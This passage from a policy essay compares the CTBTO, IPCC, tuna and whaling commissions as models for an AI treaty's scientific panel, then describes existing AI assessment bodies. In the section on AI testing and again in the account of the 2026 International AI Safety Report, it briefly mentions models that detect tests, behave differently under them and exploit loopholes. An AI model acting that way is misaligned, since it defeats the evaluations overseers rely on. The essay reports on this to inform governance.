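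The team left any punishment to the member states, which suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. Russia and Syria never accepted the team as legitimate, but its findings gave other governments a detailed account to act on, which no CTBTO bulletin would do.

The test ban's arrangement has advantages over both. Rival powers host stations and receive the same data, and a country with no spy satellites gets the same recordings as the United States. If the secretariat issued verdicts, a government that expected one against it would have a reason to interrupt data from the stations it runs. Open data also helps correct mistakes. British and German scientists could study how close the screening came to failing in 2009 because they had the recordings.

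States have equal access to the data, but some are less able to interpret it. A country with few seismologists will still rely on an ally's interpretation, and in a serious dispute it may adopt that ally's political position. An impartial verdict would be more useful to such countries than more data.

### Why an AI test result is harder to separate from judgment

An international AI body could copy this arrangement by testing models, publishing the results and leaving governments to decide whether a model is too dangerous. But an AI test result contains far more interpretation than a seismic recording does. Seismology also involves choices, such as the slope of the screening line, but a government that dislikes them can reanalyze the recording with different ones.

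Suppose a model breaks into a protected computer network in 10 per cent of independent attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent, while those who allow ten and count any success will report about 65 per cent, because the chance of failing every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Both figures are correct, but which one matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying unnoticed, and testers cannot learn that from the test.

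Testers also choose the tasks, the instructions, the tools the model may use and what counts as success. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas measuring a seismic wave does not change how rock transmits it.

Publishing complete transcripts and scoring rules would let governments check how the testers reached a score, but governments would need access to the model to test it under other conditions. They could instead agree on the conditions in advance, much as Working Group B does with screening criteria, and ask for results under several of them, such as allowing the model one attempt or ten.

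The parties to an AI treaty would still have to agree on what to test for. The test ban prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, so CTBTO staff do not have to decide what kind of event matters. A treaty against dangerous AI would have no ready-made category, so whoever chose which abilities to test would be making part of the judgment that the treaty was supposed to leave to governments.

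## How the IPCC's findings reach climate negotiators

The IPCC involves governments from the first outline of a report to the last line of its summary, whereas the CTBTO leaves them to interpret finished bulletins. When climate treaty negotiators cite the summary, other delegations can't easily dismiss it as the work of a rival's experts, because their own governments had a chance to object to every sentence.

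### From outline to approval

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its three working groups of scientists cover the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, which means limiting emissions. A full assessment includes a report from each group and a synthesis of all three. For the sixth, which ended in 2023, 782 authors assessed about 66,000 papers and received almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

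A smaller report, on climate change and cities, is a simpler example of the process. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget, and they already argue over wording at this stage. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel".

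Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the working group's elected officers choose among the nominees and may add other experts known for their publications. Each chapter team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The authors work without government supervision. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed research and must describe opposing views that have significant scientific support.

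The IPCC scheduled the first meeting of the cities report's authors for March 2025. Outside experts were to review the first draft that autumn, and governments and experts were to review the second in mid-2026. Governments are due to receive the final draft on 11 December 2026, with eight weeks to comment on its summary, and to meet to approve it in March 2027. For each chapter, two to four review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, which the IPCC later publishes with the authors' replies.

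Governments "accept" the chapters without debating each line, agreeing only that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers by debating every line, which usually takes a week. Delegates propose changes to the draft, and the authors respond from a podium. If a few delegations object to a sentence, the chair may send them to the back of the room to settle it in a "huddle". If many object, a contact group meets separately, with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

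The IPCC's procedures provide only that chapter lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the full report, but in practice these authors have something close to a veto over its wording. *The Politics of Approval* calls them the designated judges of whether a revision fits the underlying report, and De Pryck observes that changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

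The authors can keep a false statement out of the summary, but they have no formal way to restore a true one that governments delete because they can't agree on it. Their last resort is to resign. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from its synthesis report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" and agreed on a text the next day.

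### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, called calibrated language, so that a word like "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales.

Confidence measures how good the grounds for a finding are. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From those two ratings they judge their confidence, on five levels from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is a probability:

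| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

Two findings from the fifth assessment show how the likelihood and confidence scales differ. Both concern warming by the end of this century, compared with 1850–1900, in the lowest-emissions scenario. The authors judged that warming was unlikely to exceed 2°C (medium confidence) and unlikely to exceed 4°C (high confidence). "Unlikely" means a probability of at most about one in three in both cases. But the models' average for this scenario was about 1.6°C. If the models underestimated warming by half a degree, the first finding would be in doubt, while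 the second would hold even if the error were much larger.

"Medium confidence" therefore does not mean a 50 per cent chance, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading any confidence level as a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without giving a probability.

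IPCC authors also allow for errors their models share. In the fifth assessment, they rated the temperature range that covered 90 per cent of the models' results as only "likely", because the models could all be wrong in the same direction. The same kind of error nearly caused the CTBTO's computers to discard a nuclear test.

The guidance also suggests that each author write down an estimate before a discussion starts, because experts who discuss a question tend to converge on one answer and become too sure of it. The note also allows formal expert elicitation, which researchers have since used to estimate how fast ice sheets might melt.

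### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The fourth assessment's report on impacts (2007) stated that the Himalayan glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035. This was badly wrong, because many of the glaciers are far too thick to melt that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not properly address their comments.

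Governments did not catch the mistake either, because it was in a chapter and not in the summary they had approved. It became a scandal in early 2010, soon after climate scientists' stolen emails were published and gave critics another reason to distrust the field. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* traces several later changes in IPCC procedure to these two events.

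In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of how the IPCC worked, which the IPCC and the United Nations had requested. The reviewers thought the assessment process was successful overall, but they wanted review editors to make sure that authors answered serious objections. They also found that the impacts report had given "high confidence" to some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be proved wrong. This may have been a more serious problem than the glacier date error, because a wrong date is easy to correct once somebody notices it.

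Governments changed the IPCC's procedures over several meetings and completed their response to the review at a session in June 2012, IISD reported. The IPCC now has a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for investigating and correcting errors. As the reviewers recommended, governments also send written comments on the final draft of a summary before they meet to approve it. The procedures still allow authors to cite unpublished material if they can justify it, which is sensible because much of what is known about practical matters such as flood defences never appears in a journal. The same would be true of AI, where developers publish many of their test results themselves.

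### How 1.5°C became a goal

The 1992 climate convention commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but neither the convention nor the IPCC has defined "dangerous". The European Union settled on a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the convention's parties adopted that limit in Cancún in 2010. Small island states, some of which may not survive 2°C of warming, wanted a limit of 1.5°C and got the parties to promise to review the goal by 2015.

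IPCC reports normally enter the treaty process through the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, where government delegates discuss what the findings mean for the negotiations. For the review, the parties added a structured expert dialogue, held over several sessions between 2013 and 2015. Delegates questioned IPCC authors and other experts directly instead of negotiating a text about what the experts had written.

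The dialogue's final report (2015) rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. It described 2°C as a line of defence and advised governments to push that line as low as possible, though it acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust. That December, in the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

Researchers had paid little attention to 1.5°C until then, as *The Politics of Approval* points out. Governments therefore chose the number before asking for most of the science. They invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C, which it published in 2018. The report projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. To stay at or near 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 to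 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

These figures can't settle which limit is right, because that depends on whether saving the remaining reefs and the islands is worth the cost of cutting emissions that much faster. Tuvalu and Saudi Arabia can accept the same projections and still disagree about that. The science did narrow the choice by making it hard to argue that the extra half a degree made no difference.

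The IPCC's fourth assessment contained a box suggesting how developed and developing countries might divide the work of cutting emissions. Delegates debated the suggestion at the 2007 talks in Bali and eventually rejected it, but it had given them specific numbers to argue about.

No government blocked the summary of the 2018 report in October. But at the climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report because they feared others would use it to demand stronger action. Three years later, in Glasgow, the parties wrote the report's 45 per cent figure and net-zero date into their joint decision.

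The IPCC's findings also reach negotiators through the global stocktake, in which the Paris Agreement's parties review their collective progress every five years. In the first stocktake, which ended in 2023, the parties drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment and called on countries to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels. But each government still sets its own target. The climate treaty has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, so even a finding that every party accepts does not lead to a binding limit.

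The history of the 1.5°C goal suggests that governments negotiating an AI treaty need not wait for experts to find the correct threshold. They could propose one and ask a panel what would probably happen above and below it. Climate scientists could answer that question within three years because their existing models could simulate a world at 1.5°C. Nobody has a comparable model that predicts what harm an AI system trained with a given amount of compute would do.

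### What governments cut in Berlin

The best-documented case of governments cutting a summary came in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the fifth assessment's mitigation report. Representatives of 107 governments attended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

The draft summary sorted countries into four income groups and showed each group's emissions. The Center for American Progress, which compared a leaked draft with the approved text, called the removal of these groups one of the most conspicuous cuts. According to RealClimate (2014), one of the missing figures showed that emissions had risen over the previous decade in upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil but had stagnated in high-income countries.

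The climate convention still divides countries roughly as they stood in 1992 and expects more of those it lists as developed. Several delegations worried that rich countries would use the income groups to shift some of that burden. Saudi Arabia, a developing country under the convention, would have been in the same income group as the United States. In *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, King recounts Broome's charge that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia wanted to hide its members' growing emissions, and Broome called the result "mutilated".

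Delegates also cut much of the section on international cooperation, almost three-quarters of it according to Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the work on that subject. He complained afterwards that governments treated any text "inconsistent with their interests and positions in multilateral negotiations" as unacceptable, Carbon Brief reported. The approved summary also gave more weight to justice and sustainability than the draft had, and less to the need for countries to cooperate, according to RenewEconomy.

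The governments that objected to the income groups had a valid concern. Sorting countries by present income, rather than by their total emissions since 1850, affects which ones look responsible, and no measurement can show which choice is correct. Still, the authors could have met that objection by presenting both groupings. Deleting the figures left readers of the summary with neither. The material survived in the chapters and in the longer Technical Summary, which few ministers read.

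Governments do not always get their way. In 2013 they met to approve the summary on the physical science, which introduced the carbon budget. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so any temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. The summary put that limit at about 790 billion tonnes of carbon for a good chance of staying below 2°C, after allowing for other gases. People had emitted about 515 billion tonnes by 2011, which left 275 billion, or less than 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time.

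*Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the summary's reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part to pass. The summary's writers had expected trouble because of comments on their drafts, and had prepared support for every sentence.

Preparation may explain part of the difference, but the carbon budget also named no countries. Findings about who is responsible for a problem seem to have more trouble getting through line-by-line approval than findings about the problem itself. This matters for AI because a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. Governments might well approve a statement that certain capabilities are increasing, but they would be much less likely to approve a table comparing the safeguards of American and Chinese developers, even though a treaty body might need the table more.

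### Dilution or ownership

Critics of line-by-line approval argue that it dilutes the science, because each delegation can insist on another qualification and a sentence that every delegation accepts may contain little information. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, who thought that authors avoid clear statements after repeated rounds of criticism. Some dilution also happens before the approval meeting. Authors and officers use governments' comments to work out which statements a government will refuse to accept, and De Pryck notes that this can lead to self-censorship. Outsiders can't detect it by comparing a leaked draft with the final text, because the authors never wrote the statements they held back.

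Defenders reply that approval gives governments ownership of the findings. A minister whose delegation has spent a week on a summary cannot easily call it foreign propaganda. De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, found that most government comments made the text clearer and that some helped the authors be more realistic.

The four governments' refusal to welcome the 2018 report is evidence against the strong version of this argument. The United States had also stated on the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. A weaker version is better supported. Approval did not bind those four governments, but it helped other governments, which could cite the 45 per cent figure in Glasgow as agreed by the whole panel. Campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in court for much the same reason.

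The ozone panels give another reason to doubt how much line-by-line approval adds. Their scientists settle the executive summary themselves, and governments have acted on the results more decisively than on the IPCC's. This shows that governments can trust an assessment they haven't edited, though approval may still be useful, since the ozone problem was easier, with cheaper substitutes and fewer companies to persuade. As a compromise, researchers have proposed keeping the approved summary but giving more prominence to the Technical Summary, where governments have less influence over the wording.

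### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Approval also gives governments a say over when reports appear, and for nearly three years they have not agreed on dates for the seventh assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three working group reports by late 2028, when the second global stocktake ends (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this timeline.

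The arguments for a slower schedule have some merit. The IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, so they would have less than three years to finish in time for the stocktake. India argues that haste would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part. Saudi Arabia points out that governments with small staffs would have to review several long drafts at once. Critics suspect that some oil producers just want to keep the mitigation report out of the stocktake. Both motives could be at work, and delegates' public statements cannot prove the second.

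At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the dates:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

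The stocktake's technical phase, when experts and delegates review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even the two fastest options would deliver only the physical science report before then. The other reports would arrive in time for ministers at the closing summit, but too late for the technical phase.

The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). It also failed to agree a budget, when the United States' withdrawal had already strained the IPCC's finances. Governments met again online in the first week of December. On 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called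 the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" and said the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

IPCC chair Jim Skea warned in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got their way without persuading the others, because the IPCC decides by consensus and a minority can delay a decision.

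The problem will return even if Singapore produces a compromise. Stocktakes happen every five years and assessments every seven, so they coincide only once in 35 years. IPCC governments discussed the mismatch as early as 2017. They considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway through, and special reports timed for each stocktake, but could not agree on any of them.

The Montreal Protocol's parties have not had this argument, because their treaty requires an assessment at least every four years. An AI treaty could set a similar requirement, probably with a much shorter interval. If its drafters left the dates to be agreed later by consensus, a government that expected an unwelcome finding could delay the report without disputing the evidence.

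## When governments disregard scientific advice

A government that dislikes a scientific report can try to delay it, as some IPCC members have done, or let it be published and then decide against its advice. The second is easiest to see in fishing and whaling, where scientists recommend a catch limit and governments vote on it. People who design panels mostly study the Montreal Protocol, but a success alone can't show which features of its panels mattered. If a panel that governments ignored had the same strengths as the Montreal Protocol's panels, those strengths were not enough to make governments follow scientific advice.

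### The bluefin quota of 2008

Atlantic bluefin tuna fetch high prices in Japan. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets the total catch each year and divides it among its members, on the advice of a standing committee of scientists. By 2006 the eastern stock, which spawns in the Mediterranean, was badly depleted. ICCAT adopted a 15-year plan to rebuild it to the size that supports the largest sustainable catch, and aimed for a better than even chance of reaching that size by 2022.

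When ICCAT members met in Marrakech in November 2008, their scientists recommended a quota of 15,000 tonnes, according to Tag-A-Giant (2008), a bluefin research and conservation group. The scientists also wanted to close the Mediterranean spawning ground from May to July. An outside panel that ICCAT had asked to review its performance called for an immediate halt to fishing until members obeyed the existing rules.

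ICCAT's *Report for biennial period, 2008-09* (2009) records that the members set quotas of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, 19,950 for 2010 and 18,500 for 2011. The 2009 quota was a cut from 28,500 but still 47 per cent above the advice. They also extended an existing closure on the spawning ground by about two weeks. The International Union for Conservation of Nature said the quota could only lead to the collapse of the stock.

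ICCAT's rules allowed a different result, because a two-thirds majority (32 of 48 members in 2008) can adopt a quota. But members prefer consensus. *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar, 2016) records one member's complaint that colleagues withdraw proposals based on scientific advice when consensus looks unlikely, even if the proposals could win a vote. Any member can also exempt itself from a decision by lodging an objection within six months, so a majority that insists on the quota scientists recommend risks having the countries that catch the most fish opt out.

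Some fleets also exceeded the quota, so the problem was worse than the quota alone indicated. The same 2008 decision required the European Community to give up 4,020 tonnes of future quota because it had overfished in 2007, but spread the reduction over four years, with three-quarters of it in the last two.

At the same meeting, ICCAT followed its scientists' advice on the smaller western stock and cut its quota from 2,100 tonnes to 1,900 and then 1,800. The US government, which had pushed for the western cut, contrasted the two decisions in *United States Pushes for Strong Measures to Protect Bluefin Tuna* (2008). The comparison is useful because the commission, its scientific committee and its voting rule were the same in both cases. Following the scientists' advice meant cutting the quota by 14 per cent in the west, where six members share it, and by 47 per cent in the east, where many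 more do. The Independent blamed politicians with powerful fishing groups in their constituencies.

### How ICCAT changed course

A footnote to the 2008 decision allowed ICCAT's members to change the 2010 quota in response to new science or "relevant international developments". One such development came in 2009, when Monaco proposed banning international trade in Atlantic bluefin under the convention on endangered species. The ban would have cut Mediterranean fleets off from the Japanese market. That November, ICCAT lowered the 2010 quota from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500, below the level its scientists had recommended a year earlier. Governments rejected Monaco's proposal in March 2010, but ICCAT kept quotas low for several years afterwards.

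It also agreed that later quotas must give the stock at least a 60 per cent chance of recovering by 2022, and it tightened enforcement. Inspectors from different countries checked boats, observers went aboard, and every fish needed a traceable document. Spencer and colleagues report that the estimated weight of breeding fish rose from about 150,000 tonnes in 2005–2006 to 585,000 in 2013, the highest since 1950. The estimate was uncertain. The quota had been near the advised level for only the last four of those years, so better enforcement and some good breeding seasons probably explain much of the increase.

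The reviewers had reason to be lenient, since ICCAT had appointed them and Spencer had led the European Union's delegations to tuna commissions. They still judged that trade measures, or the threat of them, are probably ICCAT's most persuasive tool for getting members to comply.

ICCAT did not apply the lesson to bigeye, another overfished tuna. In 2015 it cut the bigeye quota from 85,000 tonnes to 65,000, which its scientists estimated had a 49 per cent chance of rebuilding the stock by 2028. The members could say that they had used the science, since the scientists had calculated the odds, even though the quota was slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. Unless governments agree on an acceptable risk beforehand, as they did for bluefin from 2009, they can accept a scientific panel's probabilities and still choose almost any limit.

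### The whaling formula that nobody could use

Governments in the International Whaling Commission (IWC) rejected scientific advice that would have let them permit more hunting. The IWC began as a group of whaling countries and oversaw the depletion of the large whales. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986, and promised to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits.

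Its scientific committee spent more than eight years designing the Revised Management Procedure, a safe way to calculate those limits. The procedure uses past catch records and surveys of current whale numbers, and scientists tested it on simulated whale populations. It allows no hunting of a population below 54 per cent of its pre-whaling size, and aims to let populations grow to more than 70 per cent, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*.

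The committee of about 100 scientists backed the procedure unanimously. The IWC accepted a draft in 1992 but declined to adopt the finished version at its meeting in Kyoto in May 1993. The British scientist Philip Hammond resigned as the committee's chair. He wrote that the commission had treated unanimous recommendations "with contempt" and told The Independent that the commission's reasons were political. He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the ban, because governments still had to settle how to inspect whaling fleets and whether whalers could kill humanely.

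In a reply published in The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader objected that nobody outside the committee had yet established that the procedure was safe. The objection was fair, but governments soon had an answer. An American government agency reviewed the procedure, and the committee agreed in 1994 that it had dealt with the concerns the review raised.

The International Whaling Commission then accepted the procedure, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until governments had also agreed on inspection, observers and checks on total catches, and had written the whole package into the treaty's binding schedule. Governments had good reason to want inspectors, because the procedure relies on catch records and they had learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including blue and right whales.

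Even so, many governments did not want the package finished. At the same 1994 meeting, they created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean by 23 votes to 1, with 6 abstentions, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Final Press Release* (1994). A sanctuary closes an area to commercial whaling however many whales live there. In a later policy paper, the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, Britain opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities, a position that no survey of whale numbers could change.

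The voting rule favoured the catch limit already in the schedule. Changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so if 32 countries vote, nine can keep it at zero. Members can object here too. Norway had objected to the ban and allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales in 1993. Japan had withdrawn its objection but continued to hunt under permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for scientific research.

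Talks on the rest of the package reached an impasse in 2006. According to IWMC, a group that supports whaling, Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, saying it wanted sustainable use based on scientific evidence. The ban is still in dispute, and OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* (2026) criticizes the latest attempt to weaken it.

The outcome was bad for the scientific committee but not obviously bad for whales. Governments still used the scientists' work where they already agreed that some hunting should happen. In 1994, for example, governments and the committee jointly reviewed the whales that aboriginal communities hunt, and the commission set limits such as 204 bowheads over four years for Alaska.

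### Three explanations of influence

Political scientists have attributed the influence of expert advice to the qualities of the advice, the people who bring it to governments, and what governments must give up to follow it.

David Cash and colleagues concentrate on the first in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that science is more likely to affect decisions when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient advice answers a question that decision-makers face, in time for them to use it. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and argument. Advice is legitimate when those affected believe the experts worked fairly and considered their interests and values. Improving one quality can damage another, as the UN negotiator Tony Oweke warned about government involvement in scientific panels.

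The bluefin advice did well on all three counts. The scientists recommended a specific limit in tonnes at the meeting where governments had to set the quota, outside reviewers wanted something even stricter, and the committee belonged to the members' own commission. Governments still set the quota almost 50 percent above the recommended limit. A year later they cut it below that limit. The committee hadn't changed, so its qualities can't explain the reversal.

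Cash's account is better read as a list of things that a panel needs but that won't be enough. The whaling advice was credible, and the commission had asked for it. One could argue that it was no longer salient by 1993, because most members had stopped wanting a catch limit, but if "salient" means "wanted", the account reduces to the claim that governments follow advice they want. Ozone also fits the reading of the list as necessary but not sufficient, as does the dispute over Soviet test yields, where estimates that weren't credible to both sides didn't resolve the disagreement. So does climate, where four governments refused to welcome a report on 1.5°C that their own delegates had approved.

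In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Peter Haas emphasised the role of expert networks, which he called "epistemic communities". Their members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy they want to promote. When governments are unsure what to do, members advise ministers or take official posts, and their view becomes policy in several countries at once. Ozone is his best case, because scientists and sympathetic officials inside the US government and UNEP pressed for cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

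The whaling committee shows how much the influence of scientific advice depends on shared values. Its members came from countries on both sides of the whaling dispute. They agreed on how to calculate a safe catch without having to agree on whether anyone should hunt whales, so by Haas's definition they were probably not an epistemic community. Environmental campaigners had a simpler message than the committee and more influence over the governments that held the majority. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) concludes that science usually loses influence once a dispute becomes a battle over values, though it credits better scientific advice with making the commission more protective in earlier years.

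Haas's account also explains the bluefin case poorly, because governments were not uncertain about what to do. They knew what their scientists wanted but had fishing fleets to satisfy. The seismologists who prepared for the test ban worked together for 20 years but had to wait until the nuclear powers wanted a ban. The much larger network of climate scientists has not produced binding limits on emissions.

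Cost-based accounts start from each government's interests. In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta (1994) expect a government to push for strict rules when a problem harms it badly and is cheap to fix, and to resist them when the problem harms it little and is expensive to fix. Substitutes matter because they lower the cost of fixing the problem.

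What governments stood to lose by following the advice best explains the tuna decisions. ICCAT accepted a small cut in the west but refused a large one in the east, where a fleet built to catch bluefin had no equally valuable fish to turn to. Monaco's proposal then gave governments much to lose by ignoring the scientists. Potential losses also largely explain why the CFC phase-out was fast, why progress on climate has been slow, and why nuclear powers were ready to sign a test ban after they had carried out more than 2,000 tests.

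The theory that governments disregard scientific advice when following it would be expensive does not explain whaling well. Britain and the United States had no commercial whalers to protect, and approving a formula for catch limits would have cost their economies almost nothing, but it would have angered voters. The theory can account for their refusal only if it counts that anger as well as economic losses, which makes values part of the explanation.

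Cost therefore seems to be the best guide to whether governments will follow scientific advice when they share a goal but disagree about how much to sacrifice for it. In those cases, a well-run panel can change their decisions by changing what they believe about the harm or the substitutes. Better science may not change their decisions much when they disagree about the goal itself.

### What the explanations predict for AI

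The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so their governments would lose the most from strict limits on AI. If cost is the main influence, they will follow a panel's advice on cheap measures, such as reporting incidents in a common format, well before they accept advice to halve the largest permitted training run. On expensive measures, they would probably agree to something like the 2008 bluefin quota, a real limit set well above the recommended one. A right to object like ICCAT's would make this more likely, since losing either country would leave much of frontier development outside the treaty's limits.

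Having so few countries to persuade could also help. Six members share the western bluefin quota, and they accepted their scientists' advice while the larger eastern group did not. If Washington and Beijing both came to believe that a certain kind of AI system endangered their own citizens, they would have a selfish reason to restrain it, and a panel that both trusted could help them reach that belief sooner. Cash's three qualities would then matter a great deal. Haas's mechanism looks weaker, because AI researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced systems are and many of them work for the companies concerned.

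Outside pressure would be harder to organise for AI than it was for tuna. Mediterranean fleets depended on foreign buyers, so a small country could frighten them by proposing a trade ban. The nearest equivalents for AI are restricting access to advanced chips and to large markets. The United States and its allies largely control the supply of these chips and could withhold them from others, but it is hard to see who could do the same to the United States. Countries with large markets could refuse to admit models that exceed a limit, though this would hurt some of their own businesses.

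The history of whaling shows the risk of commissioning a safety test before agreeing on its purpose. Some people want to prohibit superintelligence permanently, while others would accept a pause until researchers can show that it is safe. Both groups could vote for the same moratorium and ask the same scientists to work out when it might end. If the scientists succeeded, supporters of a permanent ban would have strong reason to call the test incomplete, as opponents of whaling did, and a country that had waited for the result might leave the treaty, as Japan did. In 1982 the whaling commission had promised only to "consider" other catch limits. An AI treaty could avoid some of this trouble by stating in advance what evidence would lift or tighten a restriction, and who would have to vote to block the change.

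## The international AI panels that already exist

Two international groups already review the evidence on AI for governments, and a scientific panel for an AI treaty could build on their work. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Neither group advises the parties to a treaty or can set limits, and nobody has asked either one to propose thresholds, rule on applications or judge whether a country has broken its commitments.

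### A report that began at a summit

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed to support a shared assessment of advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to chair the assessment. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

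Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Countries invited to the summit nominate its members, as do the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The government nominees have much less power than IPCC delegates. They comment on a draft, and more than 30 writers, many of them from universities and research institutes, decide what to do with the comments. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. For the 2026 report, the industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers accept suggestions "where appropriate", and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. A government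 could object to a table but could not remove it, whereas IPCC delegates removed the emissions figures in Berlin. Under the procedures, the writers should explain why experts disagree, and the report can include a dissenting view.

Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, provide the staff for the *International AI Safety Report*. This arrangement is quick and simple, but it depends on the hosts' goodwill. Unlike the ozone assessments, a third report is not required by any treaty.

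The 2026 report covered only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise with the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN AI Panel's work. Several of its findings would matter to a treaty. Testing a model before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised a test and exploited loopholes in it. Some companies had added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such efforts were still voluntary.

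The team had already found a year too long to wait between reports. It issued two short updates in October and November 2025.

### How the UN chose forty experts

In September 2024, governments promised a UN panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They settled its terms by consensus in August 2025, in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must do so throughout their terms.

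More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected, and the Inquirer quotes the US representative as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Even so, the panel includes two Americans and two Chinese members, the maximum per country.

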